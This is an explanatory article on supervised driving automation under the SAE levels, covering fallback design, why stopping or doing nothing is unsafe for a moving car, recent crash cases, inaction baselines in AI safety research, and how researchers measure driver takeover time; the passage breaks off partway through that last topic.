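# Supervised driving automation: why the human must stay engaged, and what the controller must do to make supervision work

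## What a mixed-control system is and how it differs from full autonomy

In supervised driving automation, a car steers, brakes and accelerates by itself while a person watches it and stays ready to step in. It is one kind of mixed-control system, in which an automatic controller acts and a human supervisor, usually the person in the driver's seat, oversees it continuously and can override it. Under full autonomy, the controller also handles its own failures, so nobody needs to watch. Most discussion of the subject uses terms from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard better known as J3016. In it, SAE, an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Levels 2, 3 and 4 are the easiest to confuse.

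### One motorway trip, driven three ways

Suppose a commuter joins a motorway, switches on her car's automation and leaves it on for forty minutes. She meets roadworks where the lane markings have worn off. Later a radar sensor fails, and finally she has to take her exit.

In a Level 2 car, the controller keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead. The driver keeps watching the road, because the controller can recognise only some of what happens there. When the lane markings disappear, it may follow the wrong line and give no warning. The safety engineer Phil Koopman points out in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that nothing requires Level 2 automation to warn the driver of a problem; she is supposed to notice it and intervene. When the radar fails, the controller may show a fault message and switch off at the same moment, leaving her to drive. She also takes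 the wheel routinely when she reaches her exit.

In a Level 3 car, the driver may look away and read while the controller drives and monitors the road. If lane markings are missing only briefly, the controller can bridge the gap with a digital map or by following the vehicle in front. If they stay missing, it issues a takeover request, which signals that the driver must resume driving. A radar failure also triggers a request, and the controller keeps driving for several seconds, slowing down, while the driver puts the book aside. The driver may not sleep, because a sleeping person cannot respond to the request. If a tyre bursts and the car pulls hard to one side, SAE International expects the driver to feel it and act even without a request.

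In a Level 4 car, the driver may sleep. If the controller cannot cope with roadworks or a broken radar, it performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as moving the car out of the traffic lanes and stopping. Near the driver's exit, it alerts her that the motorway part of the trip is ending. If she does not wake, it stops the car safely and she arrives late.

To the driver, that last alert resembles the Level 3 takeover request, but much less depends on the response. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, distinguishes trips on which you must drive throughout, trips on which you will need to drive if prompted "in order to maintain safety", and trips on which you will need to drive if prompted in order to reach your destination. The commuter's three journeys fit those descriptions in that order. The Level 2 trip fits the first because, in SAE's terms, a person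 who supervises is still driving.

| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what steers, brakes and accelerates? | Controller | Controller | Controller |
| Who or what watches the road? | Driver | Controller | Controller |
| Who or what must notice that something is wrong? | Driver | Controller, except for evident faults in the car such as a burst tyre | Controller |
| Who or what is the fallback? | Driver, immediately | Person in the driver's seat, on request | Controller |

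### The driving task, the operating domain, supervision and fallback

The driving task, which SAE International calls the "dynamic driving task", is everything a driver does in real time to operate a car in traffic. SAE lists six parts: steering; accelerating and braking; detecting and classifying objects and events and preparing to respond; carrying out the response; planning manoeuvres; and making the car conspicuous with lights, horn, signals or gestures. The task does not include choosing a destination, a route or a departure time. A Level 2 controller steers, accelerates and brakes, and does a limited share of detecting and responding to objects and events. The driver must do the rest, and so can still have much to do when not steering or using the pedals.

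The operating domain is the set of conditions for which the manufacturer designed the controller, such as road type, speed, weather, time of day and visible lane markings. All of them must hold at once, so a motorway feature that needs fair weather is outside its domain in a snowstorm, even if the motorway is otherwise suitable. SAE's Level 3 and Level 4 features must detect the limits of their domain and must not run outside it. At Level 2, SAE leaves the driver to decide when to engage or disengage the feature. Koopman thinks this is a bad idea in practice and asks how a driver is supposed to judge when scuffed road paint has become too faint for a camera. He would have every Level 2 feature enforce its own limits too.

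SAE International defines supervision as monitoring what the controller does, responding when it does something inappropriate, and completing the rest of the driving task. SAE distinguishes this from receptivity, which is the ability to notice something like a fire alarm or a ringing telephone without having watched for it. A Level 3 user need only be receptive, but a Level 2 user must not wait for an alarm, because there may not be one. SAE accepts that supervising drivers will sometimes glance away, as competent drivers do to tune a radio or adjust the heating.

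Fallback is the response once the controller can no longer drive, either because something has failed or because the car is leaving the operating domain. Whoever provides it either carries on driving or brings the car to a stable stop. SAE International treats fallback as a separate ability from driving, so some controllers that can pull over by themselves when the hard shoulder is clear are still Level 3, because they would need the human on a stretch with no shoulder. A Level 4 controller must manage the stop itself whenever a fault or the limits of its domain make one necessary. The only exceptions are rare catastrophic failures, such as the loss of main and backup power together, and even then the manufacturer may have built in a crude stop in the current lane.

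### The difference lies in who must notice

The top row of the table is the same for all three cars, so a passenger who watched only the steering wheel and pedals could not tell them apart. Adding manoeuvres would not help her, because a car that turns at city junctions and stops for red lights can still be Level 2. Marketing people and some engineers call such a car "Level 2+", a label SAE does not recognise. Koopman says an advanced Level 2 system might be indistinguishable in practice from a robotaxi. The system is Level 2 because the manufacturer states that a human supervisor is responsible for safety.

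Driverless shuttles have carried airport passengers along fenced tracks for decades, and SAE International classifies them as Level 4. They need almost no driving skill, and their operating domain is so simple that they never need a human fallback. SAE notes that a Level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather is much harder to engineer. This is one reason SAE insists that its level numbers are names and do not rank systems by sophistication or merit.

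The human's duty to notice problems also determines whether the controller may delay a takeover. At Levels 2 and 3, the controller must release control as soon as the human asks for it. SAE bases this requirement, for Level 3, on the human's role. The human is expected to react to failures the controller may not sense, such as a broken suspension part, so the controller must not be able to block a takeover. At Level 4 no human has this duty, and the controller may delay. In a tight bend, it may release the steering gradually as the person's steering shows that she is driving again. In a closely spaced convoy, it may first move the car out of the convoy.

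"Full autonomy" can reasonably describe a system in which the controller supplies its own fallback, either inside an operating domain (Level 4) or wherever a typically skilled person could drive (Level 5). SAE would not use the phrase, because it reserves "full" for Level 5 and avoids "autonomous" altogether, since some people use that word only for Level 5 and others use it for all levels of driving automation. SAE also discourages using "control" loosely, because "the driver does not have control" can wrongly suggest that the driver has lost all authority. That warning applies to a mixed-control car, where the controller computes the steering and speed but the supervisor has the authority to overrule both.

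A level describes the role that the manufacturer designed for each party, and SAE International says that no test or set of tests could establish it conclusively. For SAE, a driver who has stopped looking at the road still has "the role of driver", and a Level 3 user who has dozed off is still the fallback. So "the supervisor must notice" describes a duty, and whether people can perform that duty for hours is a separate, empirical question.

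### Sharing, trading and supervisory control

The idea of a person overseeing a partly independent machine is much older than the driver-assistance market. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied it in underwater vehicles with mechanical arms, which people operated from the surface. They distinguished between sharing and trading control. In shared control, the human and the computer act on the same task at the same time, and the computer either lightens the human's load or extends what the human could do alone. In traded control, the human hands the whole task to the computer and later takes it back. The computer may serve as a backup or replace the human during that time. In a car, a driver shares control when the driver and the controller both turn the steering wheel, and trades control by letting go and resuming later.

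Level 2 involves both traded and shared control. The driver has traded steering to the car, but they share the larger task of driving, because the car controls steering and speed while the driver watches. Level 3 is a clearer case of trading. Trading depends on detecting when the task should change hands. At Level 3 this is mostly up to the controller, while at Level 2 the driver has to work it out from the road and the car's behaviour.

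Sheridan and Verplank call the wider scheme supervisory control. A machine with sensors, motors and a computer can decide and act by itself for short periods and under restricted conditions, while a person monitors it, occasionally operates it directly, and gives it new instructions. With an arm-control system from the same period at their Massachusetts Institute of Technology laboratory, the operator could record a routine for unscrewing a nut, start it with a button, watch the arm carry it out, and take control at any point by pulling on the control stick. In *Supervisory Control Systems*, Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues (1983) found jobs of this sort in nuclear and chemical plants, aircraft, ships, urban railways and the monitoring of hospital patients. They noted that the operator's decisions can have very serious consequences and that doing the job well requires absorbing a lot of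 information quickly. Those operators supervised machines as their job, whereas the supervisor of a Level 2 car may be anyone with a driving licence.

### Three hard cases

SAE International leaves automatic emergency braking outside Levels 1 to 5, even though it can stop the car with no human input. To count as driving automation, a system has to perform part of the driving task on a sustained basis, both responding to events and carrying on between them. Emergency braking intervenes only for a moment, and the driver's job is the same before and after. Old-fashioned cruise control is also excluded, because it holds a speed but does not respond to anything on the road. A car whose only automation is emergency braking is therefore not a mixed-control system. In a Level 2 car, emergency braking can work alongside the controller as a further safeguard, and from Level 3 upwards, braking in an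 emergency is part of the controller's work.

A test car with a safety driver is harder to classify. An employee sits behind the wheel of a robotaxi in development to catch its mistakes. SAE classes the car by the design the company intends to put into production, so it is Level 4, and SAE considers it incorrect to relabel it Level 2 because someone is supervising. Koopman observes that the test car and a Level 2 car are hard to tell apart from outside, because both contain a person who watches the automation and is supposed to intervene. He worries about companies calling a robotaxi Level 2 to escape regulation. The intended product matters little for human attention. During the test, the car is a mixed-control system whatever its level, because the safety driver has to notice the controller's errors unprompted.

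The supervisor may also sit in an office, looking after several cars. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists remote support and a clearer line between Levels 3 and 4 among the main subjects of the latest revision. The revision distinguishes remote assistants from remote drivers. A remote assistant advises a car that gets stuck, while the controller still does all the driving. For example, if the car has stopped in front of an object, the assistant can see through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and tell the car to proceed. A remote driver performs some or all of the driving task in real time and can overrule the controller.

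Koopman imagines a manufacturer arguing that its cars are Level 2 because one remote person continuously supervises ten of them. The correct classification depends on what happens when that person looks at another screen. If each car can still detect trouble and stop safely, the arrangement is Level 4 with assistance. If a car detects trouble but depends on the person to respond, it is Level 3 with a remote fallback. If the person has to spot the error with no alert, it is a mixed-control system whose supervisor can give each car only a tenth of their attention.

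### Whether a single scale misdescribes the teamwork

Some researchers who study how people work with automation in aviation and military operations reject the whole approach of rating automation on a scale from 0 to 5. *Unsafe At Any Level*, their article in Communications of the ACM, argues that the scale describes what the automation can do but leaves out how the human and the automation are to work together. It compares Level 2 to a two-person assignment in which only your teammate has the instructions. At some point your teammate may become unable to continue, and you must finish the work immediately and without notice. If the team fails, it is entirely your fault.

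They call this fault leftover allocation, meaning that designers automate whatever the technology permits and assume a human will do the rest, whether or not the rest makes a coherent job. Sheridan's later comments support their criticism. The idea of levels of automation goes back to his 1978 report with Verplank, but they note that he has since written that he never meant it as "a prescription for designing automation". He singled out the car levels as a case where the scale does not suit its context.

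The SAE standard answers these critics in a general disclaimer, though it wasn't written as a reply to them. It says that the levels are "descriptive and informative, rather than normative", that they impose no requirements, and that nobody may infer from a level that a feature is safe or unsafe. SAE seems right on the narrow charge, since a designer who reads Level 2 as design instructions has misread it. The charge that the scale looks only at the machine is also somewhat overstated, because the standard describes the human's role at each level alongside the controller's.

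But under its definition of that role at Level 2, the driver "performs the remainder" of the driving task, which is leftover allocation almost word for word. The disclaimer also has little effect on how others use the levels. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration adopted them as its standard categories, and Koopman notes that many state laws apply only from Level 3 up, so the classification has legal consequences whatever its makers intended. The one thing the levels do well is assign duties, so it is probably sensible to use them only for that and to look elsewhere for evidence that a person can carry out those duties.

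### What is on the road in 2026

Supervised systems are by far the most common kind of driving automation. Koopman describes the basic Level 2 combination, lane centring with a cruise control that adjusts to the vehicle ahead, as common in newer high-end cars. General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise also let drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved roads, provided they keep watching the road. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) also handles city streets, turns and traffic lights. It is the clearest example of a car that performs nearly every manoeuvre but remains Level 2, because the driver must still supervise it.

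Manufacturers have offered only a few Level 3 features, on expensive models in a handful of countries. Mercedes-Benz began selling one, Drive Pilot, in Germany in 2022 for use in slow motorway traffic. Manufacturers add and withdraw these features between model years, so availability is worth checking for the particular car and market. The public has used Level 4 mainly in taxis. Waymo carries passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat, within service areas it defines.

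## Why doing nothing is not a safe choice in driving

The supervisor of a Level 2 car must notice the controller's errors unprompted. That would be much easier if the car could be paused, as many machines can. A worker who doesn't understand what a lathe is doing can press the emergency stop and then think, but a car at 108 km/h keeps moving 30 metres every second, even when nobody is deciding what to do.

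### Four ways of doing nothing

In a mixed-control car, "doing nothing" can mean that the controller holds its last command, the controller switches off, the car stops where it is, or the supervisor lets the controller carry on.

A controller whose camera image freezes may hold its last command, meaning it keeps sending the steering angle and speed it computed just before the freeze. Suppose this happens in an ordinary car travelling at 30 m/s in the middle of an ordinary lane, with about 0.9 m to spare on either side. If the car was pointing one degree away from the direction of the lane, it drifts sideways at about half a metre per second and reaches the line in 1.7 seconds. Holding the last speed is also dangerous. If a vehicle 60 m in front, travelling at the same speed, starts to brake at 4 m/s², the car hits it 5.5 seconds later, going 22 m/s faster than that vehicle.

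When the automation switches off, it stops sending correct commands as well as faulty ones. The steering motor stops applying force, the front wheels tend to straighten by themselves, and the car coasts. This is harmless if the driver is already steering, but otherwise nobody steers until the driver reacts.

Stopping is strictly an action, because the driver or the controller has to brake and, on a bend, steer. It belongs with the other ways of doing nothing because a stopped car needs no further decisions and people readily think of stopping as safe, even though other drivers still have to avoid the car.

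A supervisor who wrongly lets the controller carry on looks the same as one who rightly does so until the controller is about to hit something. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, investigated crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot and estimated how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of them. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes and for less than two seconds in only 8. In 82 percent of the 135 crashes for which the agency examined drivers' actions, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. In one fatal crash, in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Model Y at highway speed struck the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path. These figures don't measure how often supervisors fail, because drivers who brake in time aren't in the data. But they show that even when a hazard is visible for several seconds, a driver who leaves the response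 to the controller is not protected.

A sleeping supervisor is the extreme case of doing nothing. In October 2026 a Tesla drove through the cones and flares that closed a motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, the driver told investigators he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving engaged. Nobody has independently confirmed that the system was on at impact.

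### One second on a curve

Switching off does its damage fastest on a bend. Take a car at 30 m/s on a curve with a radius of 600 m. The bend is mild, and the passengers feel a sideways acceleration of 1.5 m/s², about 0.15 g. Now the controller switches off and the wheels point straight ahead. The car follows the tangent while the lane curves away from under it. After a distance s along the tangent, Pythagoras puts the car √(R² + s²) from the centre of the curve, and for short distances the gap between car and lane centre comes to

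offset ≈ s² / 2R

With 0.9 m to spare and R = 600 m, the car reaches the edge of the lane after about 33 m (s² = 2 × 600 × 0.9 = 1,080). At 30 m/s that takes 1.1 seconds, less time than a person who wasn't already paying attention usually needs to take over.

Real wheels take a moment to straighten, so the true figure is probably a little longer. The offset grows with the square of the distance, so a wider lane that doubles the spare room to 1.8 m adds only another 14 m, or less than half a second. Holding the last command is no better at the end of the bend. If the controller keeps the curve's steering angle when the road straightens, the car leaves the lane on the inside after the same 33 m.

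Even if the car brakes, it must be steered correctly until it stops to stay in its lane. *A Short Paper about Motion Safety* (Fraichard, 2007) gives the stopping distance as v²/2a, where v is the speed and a the deceleration. At 30 m/s, braking firmly at 4 m/s² but short of an emergency stop, the car needs 112 m and 7.5 seconds to stop. If it brakes with its wheels straight, it is still travelling at about 25 m/s when it reaches the edge of its lane, and it stops some 10 m outside the path it should have followed. On most motorways that means going through a barrier or across several lanes.

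Electrek, a news site for electric vehicles, counted Tesla driver-assistance crashes and found that leaving the lane or the road was the largest category among those for which the car's movement before the crash is public. The count doesn't separate cases where the controller switched off from cases where it steered wrongly or the driver had taken over, so it doesn't show why the cars left their lane or the road.

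### When a crash can no longer be avoided

The last chance to prevent a crash comes before the impact, sometimes well before. In *Inevitable collision states* (2004), Fraichard and Asama define an inevitable collision state as one from which every possible future trajectory eventually leads to a collision. A car travelling at high speed a few metres from a wall is in such a state, because no steering or braking can prevent the crash. A collision is still avoidable if even one trajectory escapes it, but the controller or the driver has to find that trajectory and take it in time.

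*Will the Driver Seat Ever Be Empty?* (Fraichard, 2014) gives the example of a robot inside a trash compactor. One plate moves towards another at constant speed, and the robot between them can escape only sideways. If the plates will meet in 10 seconds and the robot needs 4 seconds at top speed to reach the nearest exit, it has less than 6 seconds to decide. If deciding takes 2 seconds, the robot must look at least 6 seconds ahead, because a shorter forecast would reveal the danger too late. A robot that stands still touches nothing for the first 6 seconds, but after that it can't get out, even though the plate is still some distance away.

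Fraichard draws four rules from this. The vehicle must decide within a time limit, reason about how its surroundings will move, and look ahead by at least a minimum amount. It must also consider all obstacles together, because a move that avoids one may lead straight into another.

All four apply on a motorway. Suppose a truck stands still 200 m ahead of a car doing 30 m/s. Braking at 4 m/s² takes 112 m, which leaves 88 m, or 2.9 seconds, to decide. A controller that checked only three seconds ahead would treat the road as clear until the truck was 90 m away, when braking at this rate could no longer stop the car in time. Harder braking or a swerve might still work, so a collision isn't inevitable yet, but it becomes inevitable if the road is wet and another vehicle occupies the next lane.

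Fraichard's earlier paper was stricter about the look-ahead, requiring an infinite horizon or at least one that reached as far as a safe goal. It listed the vehicle's own dynamics as a separate criterion, because a car that ignores its braking distance can choose a position that looks free but where a collision is already unavoidable. If the obstacle is approaching at speed w, the distance needed grows from v²/2a to (v + w)²/2a, because a robot that only stops will still be hit and must then reverse until it matches the obstacle's speed.

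The same reasoning can be applied in retrospect to recorded traffic. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (2024) describes an algorithm that checks, for each moment before a collision, whether the car still had any evasive trajectory, given how the surrounding vehicles actually moved. Just before impact, it had none. In an earlier period, a collision could still become unavoidable if everyone carried on as they were. Doing nothing is dangerous in this earlier period, even though the car is in its lane and nothing has happened yet. However, the algorithm uses the recorded movements of the other vehicles, while a supervisor has to guess where they will go.

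A controller also guesses what other road users will do, and its guesses limit how much safety anyone can promise. If it assumes they might do anything physically possible, the region each could occupy grows with time until it covers the whole road, and every state counts as an inevitable collision state. If it works with probabilities, it can reduce the risk of collision but can't rule one out. Fraichard concludes that no vehicle can guarantee absolute safety among moving obstacles whose behaviour is uncertain.

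### Machines that can be switched off

An industrial robot arm has a safe off state. When someone opens the gate of its cage, a switch cuts the power and brakes hold the joints in place. Stopping may ruin a half-finished weld, but the person who walked in is safe from the arm.

On a train, doing nothing comes close to being safe. The driver has to keep a dead-man's pedal or handle pressed, and if he collapses, the brakes come on. A train takes far longer to stop than a car, but stopping usually works as a default because the rails steer the train while it slows and the signalling is meant to keep the next train out of the occupied stretch of track. A car that brakes by itself on a motorway has no rails or signalling to protect it, so it depends on its controller to keep steering and on the drivers behind it to pay attention.

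Unlike cars, aircraft can't stop, but their crews usually have more time to react. An airliner that loses all its engines at cruising height can glide for many minutes, and there is seldom anything solid nearby. If the autopilot disconnects at that height, the crew can often spend some seconds finding out what has happened. Close to the ground, pilots have roughly as little time as drivers, so they supervise the autopilot more closely. This is one reason to be careful about applying experience with autopilots directly to cars.

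Safety engineers can describe this difference using STAMP, an accident model in which a system is safe as long as a controller keeps it within limits called safety constraints (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*). The robot arm must not strike anybody, and cutting the power satisfies that constraint. For a car on a bend, the constraints include staying in the lane and keeping clear of other traffic. No single command satisfies these for more than a moment, so a controller has to keep issuing new ones.

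### Failing safe and failing operational

Engineers call a design fail-safe if a fault puts it into a harmless state, usually by removing power. The robot arm and the train are examples. A fail-operational design keeps working after a fault, perhaps less well, until it reaches a harmless state. The curve calculation shows why a car without a ready driver needs the second kind. After the fault, the car must keep steering for at least 7.5 seconds to stop in its lane if it brakes at 4 m/s². If it brakes at 2 m/s² to avoid surprising the traffic behind, it needs 15 seconds and 225 m. To keep the car steering for that long, the manufacturer has to duplicate whatever might fail: the steering motor, the power supply, the computer, and enough of the sensors to detect the lane.

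How the car uses those seconds depends on the fault. *Run-Time Risk Mitigation in Automated Vehicles* (2017) names two options for a car that needs repair, an emergency stop and "limp home", in which the car drives on with reduced capability. Either way, the car needs a plan before the fault occurs. *Limited Visibility and Uncertainty Aware Motion Planning for Automated Driving* (2018) requires the planning software to have a fallback motion available at every moment until the car is safe. The software must plan that motion for the worst way the scene could develop and allow for the time perception takes, the gap between updates and the lag in the steering and brakes. At 30 m/s, the car travels 9 m during a delay of three tenths of a second, more than a quarter of the distance to the lane edge in the curve example.

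A Level 2 car needs less equipment because the driver is the fallback if the automated steering fails. This works only if the driver can take over within about a second on a bend like the one above. Otherwise, the design is neither fail-safe nor fail-operational.

Duplicated hardware helps only when a component breaks and the car detects the break. If both computers follow the same misleading line of old road paint, no component has broken, so no fallback starts. In a Level 2 car, the human supervisor has to catch this kind of silent failure.

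### "Then let it stop"

An obvious response for a car in doubt is to brake to a halt in its lane, assuming it can still steer. Since nobody can guarantee that a collision will never occur, Fraichard (2014) proposes a weaker but achievable guarantee that the vehicle will be at rest if one does. He calls this passive motion safety. The vehicle has to look ahead only as far as its own braking time, so it can plan for the worst that others might do without ruling out every option. If everyone on the road followed this rule, there would be no collisions.

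Two American crashes show how much depends on that "if". FOX 35 Orlando's *1 dead after crash between 2 tractor trailers, Tesla on I-4* (2025) reports, citing the Highway Patrol, that a 2020 Tesla Model 3 was stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Seminole County, Florida, shortly before 9.30 pm on 6 October 2025. Two tractor-trailers approached in the same lane. One changed lanes in time, but the other veered and hit the back of the Tesla, pushing it into the first truck. The Tesla's driver died at the scene. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports that another 2020 Model 3 was stopped on the Loop 202 freeway in Mesa, Arizona, just after 3 am on 31 October when a Ford F-350 pickup hit it across the whole rear. The Tesla's driver also died.

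For most of a year, no public source connected either crash with driver assistance. Then Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* matched the Florida crash to a report that Tesla had filed with NHTSA. The match looks sound, since the place, month, vehicle model and fatal outcome agree and the time stamp is within minutes of the police time. A second Electrek article did the same for the Mesa crash. In both filings, Tesla lists the driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged" and the car as stopped, at 0 mph.

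That status covers any use of the system in the 30 seconds before impact, so a driver may have taken over before the crash, according to UA.News' *Tesla confirms driver-assistance system was active 30 seconds before fatal crash*, a report on a different collision. Tesla blacked out the crash description, the software version, and whether the road lay within the system's approved operating area, so the public can't tell whether the cars were running Autopilot or Full Self-Driving, or why they stopped. Electrek suspects phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there, but says the driver may have had a medical emergency. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* adds that the drivers may have fallen asleep and the system may then have stopped the cars. According to Phonandroid's *Une Tesla pile sur l'autoroute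 et tue son conducteur*, Tesla has telemetry, event-recorder data and on-board video from the Mesa car, which might answer both questions for that crash.

Whatever the cause, both cars were at rest when another vehicle hit them, and both drivers died. Both cars met the condition of passive motion safety, so the deaths show that a stationary car can still be in danger. If the controller braked for no reason, stopping was the error, and a supervisor who left the car there also erred by failing to move it. If a driver had collapsed and the controller stopped the car on purpose, stopping was the fallback, and it failed. Neither explanation proves that driving on would have been better. Stopping may be the best option when the driver is unconscious and the car cannot reach the shoulder, and nobody has counted the cars that stopped in a live lane and came to no harm.

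Fraichard mentions a stronger guarantee, called passive friendly motion safety, under which the vehicle is at rest in any collision and whoever runs into it had enough time to stop or steer clear. A car that stops in a fast lane at night can't meet this guarantee, because the driver behind needs the same 112 m plus the distance she covers before she realises that the lights ahead aren't moving. In 2007 Fraichard looked at museum robots that had moved among crowds for long periods without noticeable collision problems, although their software treated moving people as stationary. He conjectured that the visitors had been avoiding the robots. Visitors can step round a slow robot far more easily than a truck driver can steer round a stationary car.

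At city speeds, a stopped car is less likely to get someone killed in this way, but it can block others, so a stop that lowers the risk for the people in the car can raise it for people outside. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes robotaxis that immobilise themselves when they meet a situation they can't handle. Emergency services in San Francisco reported at least 55 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with their work, and the fire department later raised the number to 74. Not all of these were stops (the 74 include a collision with a fire truck), and none definitively led to injury through delay, but they held up crews and distracted them from the emergency. Robotaxis have also stranded themselves in groups. One group stopped on streets that a nearby concert didn't otherwise affect, reportedly because the mobile-phone network was overloaded.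 Koopman and Widen ask what would happen after an earthquake, when many cars might lose their connection at once and block the streets that rescuers need.

Staying put is sometimes safer than moving, as one robotaxi crash shows. Another vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the robotaxi, which braked hard but hit her. It then lost track of her, started to pull over to the side of the road, and dragged her along underneath. Neither "always clear the lane" nor "always stop" is therefore a safe rule, because the right choice depends on knowing what is around and under the car.

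### Whether people excuse the car that stays put

There is also a moral argument for doing nothing. Many people judge someone more severely for causing harm by acting than for allowing it, so they may be more forgiving of a car that stays in its lane and hits somebody than of one that swerves and hits somebody else. Björn Meder, Nadine Fleischhut, Nina-Carolin Krumnau and Michael Waldmann tested judgments of this kind, and Lab Manager's *To Crash or Swerve?* summarises the results.

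In one experiment, 872 people read about an autonomous car with a pedestrian suddenly in its path. If the car stayed in its lane, it had a 20, 50 or 80 percent chance of hitting the pedestrian. If it swerved, its chance of hitting a bystander on the pavement was either 50 percent or unknown. Overall, more than 85 percent of participants preferred the car to stay in its lane, and about 70 percent still did when the risk to the bystander was unknown. When both risks were 50 percent, participants found staying more acceptable than swerving. A second experiment asked 766 people for judgments after the event. If the car had stayed in its lane, whether it had hit anyone did not affect their judgments. If it had swerved, about 40 percent favoured swerving when nobody was harmed, and under 20 percent did when somebody was.

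Participants in these scenarios compared an emergency stop in a straight line with an emergency stop while swerving. No version let the car continue without braking, so the results don't show leniency towards doing nothing. The researchers interpret staying in lane as a default because it fits the ordinary rules of driving, keeps the car easier to control, and doesn't require estimating the risks elsewhere. The results support a car that brakes hard and predictably when it can't compare the dangers, even where swerving would do less harm on average. They don't support a controller that does nothing, and they don't concern a human supervisor.

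Doing nothing is even harder to excuse when the driver is supervising automation. People may forgive a bystander for not stepping in, but a Level 2 driver has accepted the job of stepping in. Digital Trends reports that after the Fairfield crash, the California Highway Patrol said driver-assistance technology doesn't relieve drivers of responsibility for operating their cars.

### Inaction as a baseline in AI safety research

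Researchers in AI safety have met the same difficulty in trying to keep a learning agent from damaging other things while it does its task. For example, a robot told to carry a box across a room shouldn't knock over a vase. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) says that most existing approaches measure such side effects against an "inaction" baseline, in which the agent does nothing.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) note that a baseline of doing nothing is hard to define, since suddenly ceasing to act "may be anything but passive". Their example is someone carrying a heavy box, and this part of their paper doesn't discuss driving. They suggest comparing the agent with a policy that is known to be safe, even if it does the task less well.

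Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalize an agent for side effects by comparing the result of each action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that step. They define doing nothing as having the same effect as being turned off. This baseline works well in most of their small test worlds, with vases and conveyor belts. But the agent escapes the penalty for any damage that would also have happened in the baseline, and a car turned off on a winding road is about to crash, so the agent would not be penalized for crashing it. Krakovna and colleagues call this baseline problematic and suggest "following the road" instead. A policy of following the road has to steer and brake the whole time, so it is hardly inaction in the ordinary sense.

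## Why the supervisor must be engaged before anything goes wrong

A moving car can't wait while somebody works out what has gone wrong, so someone has to correct the controller's errors on the move. In a Level 2 car that is the driver. She might hope to be on call, like a doctor who sleeps until the telephone rings, and start paying attention once there is trouble. The argument against this has four premises:

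1. The controller will meet situations it cannot handle.
2. It will not always detect them in time to alert the driver.
3. No form of non-action keeps the car safe in the meantime.
4. The time left is often shorter than a disengaged person needs.

If all four hold, the driver must already be engaged when the controller fails. She must be ready to steer or brake, and watching the road closely enough to follow what the traffic is doing.

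In *The road to automated driving*, Martens and van den Beukel (2013) made an early version of this argument, reasoning that if a controller hands back control because it can't brake hard enough to prevent a collision, the driver very probably won't take over safely either. Koopman says that a drive can go from fine to a fatal crash within a few seconds, while a supervisor who has tuned out can easily need tens of seconds to understand the road again. He cites no measurement for the tens of seconds. Most measured times are much shorter, but they are for how long drivers take to first move the wheel or pedal.

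### Limits that nobody announces

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling at 74.7 mph in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, with BlueCruise in its hands-free mode. A Chevrolet ahead of it swerved into the next lane to avoid a stationary Honda CR-V. The Ford hit the Honda, whose driver died. The Ford's data show that neither the driver nor the car's systems braked or steered before the impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes the crash in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026).

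The driver had to spot the stationary Honda unaided because BlueCruise couldn't be relied on to handle it, partly by design. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control doesn't slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have detected but never registered as moving. Ford told the NTSB that at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge support for a stopped car, and that sudden braking for no reason affects the traffic behind. The car also had automatic emergency braking, but Ford doesn't expect current systems of this kind to identify a stationary car with enough confidence at high speed and at night. The owner's manual warns that the cruise control is not a collision-avoidance system, but it doesn't mention the 65 mph limit.

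ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), a technical report on human performance in automated driving, defines a silent failure as a limitation that the automation neither recognises nor communicates to the user. The cause may be an internal fault or a misinterpretation of the surroundings.

A controller that follows old road paint can't easily detect the error, because it checks its position against the same camera image that caused the error. The engineers could make the controller alert the driver whenever its lane estimate is at all uncertain, but then it would raise many false alarms, which Ford was trying to avoid.

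ISO also sorts limits by how much warning they allow. A controller can announce a motorway exit minutes ahead. A construction site gives the driver some time to take over. A limit set by sensor range requires the driver to act at once, and ISO considers this kind typical of Level 2.

The third premise is already well supported. On the mild bend described in the previous section, a car whose steering switched off reached the edge of its lane in 1.1 seconds. Whether the fourth premise is true depends on how fast people respond.

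### How researchers measure takeover time

In a typical experiment, a volunteer in a driving simulator reads or watches a film while the car drives itself. A tone sounds, and a few seconds ahead two crashed cars block the lane. The computer records when she turns the wheel by more than two degrees or presses the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way. Takeover time is the time from the tone to that input. When there is no tone, researchers measure from the critical event, such as when an obstacle comes into view.

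In between, her eyes move from the book to the road and her hands go to the wheel. Some researchers end the measurement here, when she is physically able to steer. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) prefer to measure until the first deliberate input. They note that the time people need to get their hands and feet into position hardly changes between scenarios, perhaps because the movement is largely reflex.

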